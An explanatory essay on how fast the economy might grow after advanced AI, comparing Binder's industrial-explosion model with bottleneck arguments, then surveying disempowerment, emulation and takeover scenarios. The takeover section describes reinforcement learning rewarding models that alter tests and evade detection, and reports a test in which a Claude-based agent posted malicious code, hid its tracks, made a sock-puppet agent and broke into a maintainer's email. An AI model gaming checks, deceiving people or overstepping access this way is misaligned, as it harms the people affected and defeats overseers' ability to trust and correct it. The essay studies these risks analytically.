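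The result also depends on how many hours the machines run. In Binder's "emergency" case, every plant works day and night, as in wartime, with normal pauses for maintenance. For his upper limit, he assumes every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. He expects an automated economy to fall between the two. Each row of the table adds an allowance to those in the rows above it.

| Allowance added | Emergency: growth rate | Emergency: doubling time | Continuous: growth rate | Continuous: doubling time |
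|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years | 1.38 | 0.5 years |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 1.26 | 0.6 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years | 1.20 | 0.6 years |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 0.95 | 0.7 years |
| Some consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 0.57 | 1.2 years |

With no consumption, the economy would double in 1.2 years at emergency hours and in about nine months if production never stopped. These figures assume average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Six months is about right for a building that takes a year to put up, because builders install some materials early and others just before they finish. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. Even with average delays of six months for equipment and two years for buildings, Binder's growth rate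 at emergency hours would be 0.46, before allowing for costlier mining and energy.

Binder treats consumption using a standard economic model in which a planner weighs present consumption against faster growth. The planner chooses a growth rate of (g − ρ) / θ, where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as they get richer. The figures in the table fit a ρ of about 0.1 and a θ of about 1.5. They are illustrations, since nobody knows how much the owners of such an economy would choose to save.

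The cost of robots and computing affects growth more than some of Binder's statements suggest. He writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect growth, but in the detailed results it lowers the growth rate at emergency hours from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. The economy would still be growing far faster than any has before. Growth would be slower still if replacing a worker took a hundred times as much computing as Binder's central estimate, which is within the plausible range.

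Binder checks whether the result holds outside the United States by repeating the free-labour calculation for 18 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, at current working hours. He excludes Ireland, where multinational companies' accounting inflates output, and the United Kingdom, where the capital figures look wrong. The other 16 range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, which corresponds to a doubling time of 1.3 years. The figure for the United States is also 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the more detailed American tables, which suggests that the coarser international data give slightly low answers.

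The agreement between countries makes a simple error in the American data unlikely, but it doesn't test the assumptions, because every country's figure relies on the same ones. The American calculation is also less detailed than its 398 industries suggest, because its capital figures cover only about 70 broader industries. The detailed industries within each group therefore share a single ratio of capital to output.

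### Getting there from today's economy

The von Neumann rate applies once an economy has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops, homes and offices and too few machine-tool plants, so its first doubling would take longer. Binder models the transition using a simpler division of the economy into 71 industries, a planner who aims for the fastest growth, and a rule that consumption must not fall below its present level.

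Machinery and metals could double within months because they are small at the start. Electricity would take longer, since it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. Every industry uses energy, so Binder treats electricity and other utilities as the best single measure of the whole economy's size. If half of national income is invested and the average construction delay is six months, utilities take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 to double again. If 30 per cent is invested and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes almost seven years. Tearing down existing buildings and machines for parts would save a few months at most, because most of them are in use or, like houses, would be little help in building factories.

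According to Binder, physical goods would become more expensive in the early years, because investors would bid against everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Factories might even hire more people while the boom lasted. Meanwhile, the number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

Starting small would delay this surprisingly little. Binder also considers a case where investors put a fixed share of national income each year into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if that share is 13 per cent, and in about twelve if it is 0.1 per cent. Cutting the investment to less than a hundredth adds only seven years because the sector's own growth soon far exceeds what investors add.

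### Testing the assumptions

Binder describes economists' usual forecast of slow growth as an implicit prediction that full automation will not happen. His model gives this some support, since neither construction delays nor the extra cost of mining and energy brings growth down anywhere near 3 per cent. But his "full automation" is a demanding condition. It need not include doctors, lawyers or babysitters, but it must cover practically all work in construction, mining, manufacturing and power generation. He argues that if people still did one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short, though many economists would dispute this. Input-output tables cannot show whether robots can meet the condition, because that depends on technology.

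The estimate is too low in some ways because it assumes that production methods stay the same. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers methods better suited to an economy with cheap labour and fast-growing capital. Automated firms would not need offices, staff canteens or payroll departments, and removing these raises the growth rate to 0.88. Machines could also be cheaper and less durable. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine designed to last thirty years soon becomes a negligible part of the total stock, so the money is better spent on several flimsier machines now.

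Some older production methods could also speed up growth. According to the old tables, the von Neumann growth rate of the United States has more than halved since 1947 because industry replaced workers with expensive machinery. This made each worker more productive but increased the capital needed for each unit of output. With cheap robots to do the work, some of the older methods would become attractive again. Binder estimates that all these changes together would give a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

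That range is less secure than his original result. The AI model Claude estimated the most that designers could cut the cost of each type of equipment, and no measurements support those estimates. Construction delays also cancel more of the benefit of productive machines as growth speeds up. In the one-industry example with a six-month delay, machines ten times as productive would raise the growth rate less than fivefold, from 0.47 to about 2.2. Better technology could also shorten the delays, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests elsewhere that a stripped-down solar power system could double in weeks.

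In other ways, the assumption that production methods stay the same may be too generous. The model depends on robots taking over processes designed for people without disrupting them, and on new factories performing like the average existing one. It also treats the United States as a closed economy, as if domestic industry could make the goods that Americans now import using its usual methods. This matters most for specialised products such as advanced chips, whose makers might not be able to expand as fast as their industry's average suggests.

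Societies can choose how much of their output to reinvest. In his article, Binder describes an economy that reinvests half, and says its output and consumption would both double every 20 months. He thinks half is probably too low, because anyone who reinvested less than their rivals would soon fall behind. If two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half, the other would be producing more than twice as much after two years. In an interview with Forethought, he argues that agreements to grow slowly would be unstable for the same reason. Competition does encourage reinvestment, but countries regularly accept slower growth to protect other interests, and the calculation cannot show which pressure would be stronger. As Grilo writes in a comment on *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Binder's work shows that an industrial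 explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

### Who would buy the output?

Production normally ends with a customer, and households would not want twice as many cars every year. If machines had taken their jobs, many people could not afford a car at all. It might therefore seem that an industrial explosion would soon collapse for lack of buyers.

At the fastest growth rate, the economy produces mostly machinery, metals and buildings, so the main customers would be other producers seeking to expand, rather than households. But a company buys machines because it expects to sell what they make, and using machines to build more machines is worthwhile only if somebody eventually wants something they produce.

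People still want much more than is produced today. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output would have to double more than three times, which would take about seven years at a doubling time of 2.2 years, not counting the slow start. Cheap production would also create demand for things that few people can afford now, such as custom-built houses and round-the-clock personal care. Governments might want even more, since demand for weapons and the industry behind them has no natural limit when how much a country needs depends on what its rivals have.

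Lost wages would change who the customers were, but would not necessarily reduce their total spending power. The income from selling the output has to go to somebody, whether the owners of the machines, the state that taxes them or the people the state passes the money to. Demand would be a serious limit if the income went to a small group who already had most of what they wanted and faced no rivals. Growth could then stop well short of what the machines allowed, even while many people remained poor.

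## The case that scarce inputs will keep growth ordinary

The American economy has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year through half a century of rapid progress in computing. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who points out that an ordinary desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Someone who knew in 1970 how cheap computing would become might reasonably have predicted much faster growth.

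Many economists expect AI to repeat this pattern. They accept that it may be as important as electricity, but think its effects will depend on what machines still cannot do and on how long people take to change how they work. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk about explosive growth, Matt Clancy grants that some countries have grown at double-digit rates, but points out that earlier transformative technologies did not bring explosive growth.

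### From invention to adoption

The best-known statement of this position is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but did so through people and institutions. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) divides AI's spread into the economy into four stages. Researchers improve what AI models can do, companies turn the models into products, early users learn to work with them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. He expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has barely begun, even in software engineering.

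His main example is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced steam with electric power and changed nothing else, and gained little. The larger gains came when they used electricity wherever they needed it and rearranged the building around the assembly line. That took about 40 years, partly because it also required new training, hiring practices and labour laws.

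Narayanan finds a similar obstacle inside individual jobs. Software engineers decide what to build, write the code, test and maintain it, and take responsibility for it. Writing the code was about a third of the work. If AI made that third instantaneous, the same engineers could produce only one and a half times as much software.

Reliability is another obstacle. Narayanan's team compared models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. An AI agent that scores 70 per cent might always succeed at the same seven tasks out of ten, and a business could safely give it those seven. Or it might fail unpredictably at any of the ten tasks three times in ten, and somebody would have to check all its work.

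Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that having access to a technology is different from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used one on a typical day. But usage rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so some barriers that look like human habit disappear when a company improves the product.

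Kapoor and Narayanan have kept to this position since. In May 2026 they reported in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their argument about slow effects on jobs but rejected their views on risk. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study such bottlenecks, and they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Even then, Narayanan argues, a new medicine would have to go through clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years.

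Binder replies that slow adoption delays an industrial explosion but does not prevent one. He writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of adoption matter little beside that uncertainty. He also expects AGI to spread faster than cars or railways did, because taking on an AI worker would be more like hiring a skilled person than installing a new kind of machine. Narayanan disputes this, since the "drop-in replacement" failed in the steam-powered factories, and 40 years would be a serious delay. Binder's reply is strongest for a company that builds an automated factory on an empty site and has no old routines to change, and much weaker for hospitals and courts.

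The historical comparison also has a logical weakness. *AI as Normal Technology* argues from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with past technologies. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects that a technology can arrive gradually at first and still turn out to be unlike its predecessors. A slow start is therefore weak evidence about how large the change will eventually be.

### Acemoglu's forecast

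The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each, a shortcut known as Hulten's theorem. According to MIT Sloan, he estimated that AI could profitably do only about 5 per cent of tasks within the decade. Together, these figures imply a saving of about 13 per cent on each affected task. His estimate for the gain in GDP was higher, at 1.1 to 1.6 per cent, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*.

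Other economists soon disputed the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same kind of calculation with different evidence and got 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much. Binder objects that the forecast in effect assumed AI would keep its 2023 abilities for a decade. He is right that this assumption has aged badly. By August 2026, he writes, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. The method is sounder than the inputs, but it is an approximation for small changes. Once machines do most of the work, the result depends on how the remaining tasks fit together with the automated ones.

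### When one task holds back the others

In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of its booster rockets. Economists use the accident to illustrate "weak links", tasks that limit the result however well the other tasks are done.

Suppose making one unit of a product takes 20 different tasks, each requiring an hour of work, and no task can replace another. A workforce of 2,000 people, with 100 on each task, makes 100 units an hour. Machines then take over 19 of the tasks and do them instantly and at no cost.

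1. At first output stays at 100 units an hour, because the 100 people on the last task work no faster than before. The other 1,900 have nothing to do.
2. The 1,900 retrain and join them. The last task now gets done 2,000 times an hour, so output rises to 2,000 units, twenty times the original level.
3. Better machines cannot raise output any further. Growth now requires more people, or people who work faster.

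Binder's point about one task in twenty depends on the second step. He adds that engineers would probably have automated the last task as well by the time production had grown twentyfold. Growth of that size takes about 150 years at 2 per cent a year, and reaching it in 40 years would require nearly 8 per cent a year. Even with a permanent human bottleneck of this size, growth could therefore be extraordinary for several decades.

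Moving workers is harder in practice than in the example. If the last task is surgery, most of the 1,900 workers will never do it. Adding workers also does not relieve some bottlenecks. More staff can run more clinical trials at the same time, but they cannot make a five-year trial finish in one year.

### How easily one task can replace another

Few products need their inputs in fixed proportions. When nurses are expensive, a hospital can buy more monitoring equipment, though only up to a point. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If machine work becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to human work, businesses use about σ per cent more of it relative to human work. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements, and businesses spend a smaller share of their money on the input that got cheaper. When σ is above 1, tasks replace one another easily, as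 email replaces letters without requiring more postal workers.

The usual formula for total output Y is

Y = (Σ aᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the amount of each task and the weights aᵢ add up to 1. Give all 20 tasks equal weight and let 19 of them become unlimited. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the unlimited tasks contribute zero to the sum and only the human task is left. Output then rises by a factor of

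20^(σ/(1−σ))

if workers stay where they are. If everyone moves to the human task, there is 20 times as much of it, and the factor becomes 20^(1/(1−σ)).

| σ | Rise in output if workers stay put | Rise in output if freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | none | 20 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |
| 0.75 | 8,000 times | 160,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

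The twentyfold ceiling is thus the strictest case. Even a little flexibility raises it considerably, because businesses find ways to make each unit with less of the human task.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a σ of 0.3. They cite studies with estimates of about 0.3 to 0.7 for how easily machines as a whole replace workers as a whole. In their model, the figure for individual tasks must be lower, because those estimates also include the effect of machines taking over new tasks. The history of computers supports a low σ. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent more recently. If σ were above 1, that share should have risen. This is good evidence about the tasks that computers already did, but it does not show how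 many more tasks AI will take over.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate that GDP would rise by less than a fifth if AI did a third of the economy's work, roughly all cognitive labour, with infinite productivity. But that calculation holds everything else fixed, including the number of people in the remaining jobs. If the half of the workforce that lost its old work all moved into physical jobs, with no extra machinery, the same formula gives a gain of about 48 per cent. If the stock of machinery eventually doubled too, output would more than double. The small figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption that office workers don't become electricians or carers, which is fair for the first year or two but poor over a generation.

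### Why past automation produced steady growth

In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a model that treats AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. It helps to explain how machines could take over so much work without growth speeding up. The key quantity in such models is the share of tasks that people still do. Going from 80 to 90 per cent automation halves that share, and so does going from 90 to 95 per cent. If there are enough machines, each halving raises output per worker by the same factor, so growth is steady when the share halves at a steady rate.

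Jones and Tonetti's figures fit this well. They estimate that people did 67 per cent of tasks in American business in 1950 and 19 per cent in 2023, so the human share halved about every 40 years. With σ at 0.3, that pace implies that output per worker grows about 2.5 per cent a year, which is close to the actual record. If the share halved every four years, growth would be about 25 per cent a year. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, stresses how much automation a real acceleration needs, since even a computer that solves equations very quickly still needs a person to decide which ones to solve.

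In Jones and Tonetti's model, automating a task brings no immediate gain, because a business switches to a machine when the machine costs the same as a worker. The gain comes later, because machines then improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do. They calculate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines on tasks already automated, 87 per cent of later productivity growth would have been lost. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, attributes about half of past economic growth to automation.

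These results depend on data from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which Jones and Tonetti used to find out which tasks machines had taken over and when. They call the measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half the tool's estimate, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They then run the model forward, letting automation speed up research, which speeds up automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040. In the model, incomes then become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

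In the slower scenario, Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which people always do 3 per cent of them. The two are indistinguishable for about 75 years, although the debate focuses mostly on the tasks that stay human. Growth stays ordinary in both because machines take over the remaining tasks slowly.

### Cost disease

If some tasks stay human, they will take up a growing share of what people spend. Economists call this cost disease, an idea William Baumol made famous. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' wages have to keep up with wages in industries where each worker now produces far more. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with factory goods.

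The 20-task example shows how large this effect can be. In the table, σ is 0.5 and all the workers have moved to the one human task, so they do 20 times as much of it as before.

| Amount of each automated task, compared with the start | Total output, compared with the start | Share of spending on the human task |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 20 times | 5% |
| 100 times | 83 times | 21% |
| 1,000 times | 290 times | 72% |
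| 10,000 times | 385 times | 96% |
| Unlimited | 400 times | 100% |

By the fourth row, doubling automated production again would raise total output by less than 2 per cent. In the long run, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the human task, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a per cent a year.

Binder accepts that services such as babysitting would become expensive compared with manufactured goods, but denies that this would stop physical production from expanding. Both sides can be right, because an economy in the fourth row could double its steel, robots and power stations in a year and still report GDP growth of 2 per cent. Binder counts physical quantities because military power and material living standards depend on how much gets built. GDP is the better guide to how much richer people feel when they most want services that take human time, such as nursing.

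Growth also depends on which tasks are automated last. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include running a kindergarten, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, and rewiring a renovated building. Their model treats all such tasks as essential to a single total output. But robot factories do not need kindergartens, so leaving childcare to people would not limit how fast the factories could multiply. Leaving electrical work to people would limit it, because every factory needs wiring.

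### Disputes about AI and disputes about economics

Aghion, Jones and Jones found that explosive growth is possible if AI automates all production and all research, and Jones and Tonetti get the same result when machines eventually do every task. Whether machines can do the last tasks, and how soon, is mainly a question about AI and robotics. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement largely to the weight that economists give to weak links. The timing of automation matters at least as much. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario, because its author expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows. Reliability also matters, because an agent that fails unpredictably has not really taken over a task.

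The value of σ and the speed at which office workers could retrain are both economic questions. The two sides also make very different assumptions about investment. Jones and Tonetti hold investment at 20 per cent of GDP, whereas Binder's fastest growth rates require an economy to reinvest everything. As the earlier one-industry example showed, a fully automated economy that saved at today's rate would fall far short of doubling every year, however capable its robots were.

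A sufficiently capable AI might speed up adoption by redesigning a company's work by itself, saving much of the 40 years that factory owners needed, but it could not repeal a licensing law. Some work may also stay human because customers want it to. Professional sport is on Jones and Tonetti's list, and people would still go to watch human sprinters even if a robot could outrun them all.

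## The case that people will lose their place

People could fare badly whether growth is fast or slow. They might gradually lose influence as companies and governments come to need them less. AI systems with their own aims might take control within a few years. Software copies of people might work so cheaply that nobody could live on a wage. Writers who worry about these outcomes disagree about which is most likely, and a few others would welcome some of them.

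### When institutions stop needing people

People steer economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a less visible influence may matter more, which is that companies, states and cultures cannot run without people and so have to serve them to some extent. No society has ever existed without that dependence, so nobody knows how institutions would behave if it ended. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to end it gradually, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

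In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and workers have received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. People can buy a coffee on the way to work mainly because an employer needs their labour. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to the tasks that remained. If AI could do nearly all mental work and robots the rest, few tasks would remain for people to move to. Companies would then produce mainly for the machines' owners and for one another.

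Several pressures push companies to replace people with AI. A company that insists on human approval for every decision is slower than a rival that does not. Companies can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing, without paying a minimum wage or payroll tax. Once students and employers expect a job to disappear, they stop investing in the skills it needs, which makes the people who do it easier to replace.

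Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise while people still do the tasks that limit output, then collapse shortly before machines take over the last of those tasks. High wages partway through automation would therefore be a poor guide to the outcome. People might end up richer than today but with almost no influence over what the economy produces. In a worse case, machines would outbid them for land and energy until people could not afford food.

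States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers gave governments a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Kulveit and colleagues write that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan helped to bring about democracy within two generations by investing in education and the rule of law. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. A ruler with automated surveillance and weapons would no longer face the risk of such a refusal.

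Culture is the most speculative part of the argument. Some ideas spread because they help the people who hold them, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now, an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens if AI systems write, pass on and respond to most of what circulates. *Artificial, Self-Replicating Meme Machines* argues that once the machines that copy ideas can also copy themselves, the ideas can go on evolving whether or not people survive.

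Kulveit and colleagues give a much milder example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The case shows that a pattern of behaviour can spread from one model to another, but also that people can still suppress one they dislike, since developers now usually train Sydney out.

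The state could make up for lost wages by taxing the machines' owners and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens who live on state payments would depend on the government while losing their own economic influence over it. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them, as tobacco companies did for decades.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. The objection has some merit, because mass unemployment could cause riots, bank failures and a collapse in sales, and AI companies need customers, electricity and a working chip industry. A crisis might therefore halt the process before it was complete. That would be less likely if people grew richer as they lost influence, because fewer would have a reason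 to rebel.

### What oil-rich states can show

Governments that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, already need their citizens less than most governments do. They can tax people very little, which gives people less reason to take part in politics, and can spend the oil money on keeping the army and the elite loyal. Binder argues that full automation could make every state resemble them. He compares citizens to horses, which worked in fields and carried cavalry until engines made them unnecessary. He also expects the balance of power between countries to shift, because a state with few people but an automated industry could field more firepower than a far more populous rival without one.

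Oil states show that a government can last for decades without relying on most of its citizens for revenue, and that citizens can be prosperous without having political power. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates give their citizens generous public services but very little say over who governs, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment.

Political scientists still dispute how far oil itself weakens democracy, since oil-rich countries also differ from others in their history, neighbours and earlier institutions. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which may mean that strong institutions survive if they are in place before the money arrives. But Norway still taxes its people and needs them to work, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state can do without them.

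No other oil state has tested that either. All of them employ human soldiers, police and engineers, even if many of the engineers come from abroad, so their rulers still have to fear a mutiny. In this respect the evidence probably understates the danger. Oil also stays in one place, where a government can easily take control of it, whereas the income from AI might go to companies that could move elsewhere. Unlike the Gulf states, a government might then depend on those companies as it once depended on its taxpayers.

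### Companies that trade without people

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has described how an economy could leave people out without anyone intending it. His story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with software that helps managers make decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their job, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, construction, property and utilities, can make deals faster with one another than with companies run by people. Eventually they supply one another with everything they need, forming what Critch calls a "production web".

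For some time people do well, because goods are cheap and workers who lose their jobs get generous payments. Regulators cannot follow the deals, and they have no case under competition law because consumers are not worse off. By the time people realise that the companies no longer serve them, they cannot live without the companies' products. The web then uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines do not need. In *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) compare people at this stage to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and so have to protect the tree.

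Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, banks automate themselves to keep up. Every version ends the same way because competition drives the process, no matter who takes each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one member wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler rejoins them. Making one company or one AI system safer would therefore not be enough.

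Something similar happened on a small scale in the "flash crash" of 2010. Trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off American shares in minutes, which none of the companies wanted. People were able to reverse the damage because they still ran the markets.

The story is less convincing about the companies' owners. An AI that served its company's shareholders faithfully would pay them dividends and would be unlikely to let them run out of water. Boards might still loosen their control, since a company that waits for its directors loses business to one that does not, and many small departures from what the directors wanted could add up. Owners could plausibly lose track of their companies this way. Extinction would require much more. Either owners and governments everywhere would have to fail to agree on a remedy while food ran short,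 even with capable AI systems to advise them, or the AI systems would have to pursue something other than their owners' interests. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Critch put the chance of extinction through this kind of gradual handover at about 50 per cent. The story shows how it could happen but cannot support a figure that high.

### AI systems that take control

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he now sits on the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. In 2019 he expected a slow-moving catastrophe and thought a sudden loss of control unlikely. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

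*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI systems with their own goals would make the decisions that matter, which people make now. Anyone who tried to stop them, even an American president, would have no more success than one person fighting the US military. Christiano thinks the chance of this is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shorter-term figures in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He puts the risk over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers take no precautions that would slow them down. He also sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year at the present pace. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that he expects at least three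 in ten superintelligences built this hastily to escape control.

Other well-informed people give different odds. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. These are all personal judgements, but Christiano's carries some extra weight because he has moved towards a view he used to reject.

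He expects a takeover so soon mainly because AI development is becoming automated, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He expects a conflict because of how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a person or program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whether or not it is what the developers wanted.

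Suppose developers ask a model to repair a program until it passes a set of tests. The model can fix the program, which works 60 per cent of the time, or alter the tests, which goes undetected 80 per cent of the time. Tampering earns a higher average score, so training encourages it. If the developers penalise every case they catch, careless tampering no longer earns a high score, but undetected tampering is rewarded as much as before. Training could then produce a model that tampers with tests less often but is harder to catch.

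Christiano extended this reasoning in a statement on joining OpenAI's board, quoted in the Chinese news report *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (凤凰网, 2026). He said that a model that pursues reward, or goals connected with reward, may have reason to undermine human control, acquire power and resources, and hide what it has done, because these could help it succeed. He added that recent incidents had shown this to be more than a theoretical possibility.

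One incident he described in Toronto came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, to complete a challenge. When the people who maintained the code got in its way, it covered its tracks, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and supported its request, and broke into a maintainer's email.

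This is good evidence that a model will deceive people who stand between it and a goal. It is weaker evidence of a lasting ambition, since the agent was trying to finish a task it had been given. To take over, AI systems would have to pursue similar aims across many situations for a long time without being detected, and be capable enough to win.

The AI systems would not have to be self-sufficient, because if they controlled governments, companies and weapons, they could keep people working for them. On this route people would lose control first and their jobs later, the reverse of the order in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

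### Copying people until wages collapse

Machines might also replace people by running emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains that would behave as the originals do. Nobody has made one, and AI has advanced without them. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson worked out how an economy of emulations might operate and concluded that their wages would fall to roughly the cost of running them.

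Suppose a lawyer's work sells for $60 an hour and running an emulation of her costs $6 an hour in computing. Each new copy makes a profit of $54 an hour, so somebody will want to make more. But then more lawyers compete for the available work. If the hourly wage falls by a quarter each time the number of lawyers doubles, the figures look like this.

| Lawyers, compared with the start | Hourly wage | Profit on a new copy |
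|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | $54 |
| 4 | $34 | $28 |
| 16 | $19 | $13 |
| 64 | $11 | $5 |
| 256 | $6 | none |

Copying stops at 256 times the original number, when another copy would not earn enough to cover the cost of its computer. A human lawyer who needs $15 an hour for food and rent would have to quit much earlier, at about 28 times the original number. When copying stops, clients spend about 26 times as much on legal work as at the start, and all of the money goes to the owners of the computers.

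Greater demand would raise wages only until people made more copies. If computing became cheaper, wages would fall further, because copying would again be profitable. Thomas Malthus similarly predicted two centuries ago that human population growth would keep wages near subsistence. Rich countries escaped this because output grew faster than the population. A workforce that its owners can copy would grow as fast as factories could make computers.

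Even if only one emulation in a thousand agreed to be copied, ten extra doublings would make up the difference. An exceptional lawyer could limit how many copies of her were made to keep her price high, but only until someone nearly as good allowed more. Competition would also favour those who did the most work per hour of computing. Kulveit and colleagues summarise Hanson's result as a population made up mostly of short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people.

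The short lives follow from the same costs. An emulation that works eight hours and then spends sixteen sleeping and relaxing needs 24 hours of computing for each working day. A copy that starts rested, works eight hours and then ends needs only eight, so it can charge a third as much.

The argument about human wages does not depend on emulations. Any AI that could fully replace the lawyer at $6 an hour would have the same effect on her pay. She would be safe only if clients insisted on a human, if she did something the AI could not, or if the law limited how many copies anyone could run. Such a law would also have to apply in every country from which her clients could buy legal work.

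### Those who welcome successors

Some people think such a future could be good even if humans had little part in it. In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Moravec (1993) expected robots to progress from the abilities of a reptile to those of a mammal, a primate and finally a person, reaching human level in the 2030s. Humanity would then have produced a "worthy successor" or, seen another way, overcome the limits it had inherited. He expected general-purpose robots to be working in factories and some homes by 2010, which proved far too early, but whether such a future would be good does not depend on his dates.

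Those in favour compare machines to children. Parents do not usually feel cheated if their children surpass and outlive them. If knowledge, friendship and enjoyment are what make a civilisation worth having, it should not matter whether the minds that have them are made of cells or circuits. Machines could also learn faster than people and live where people could not.

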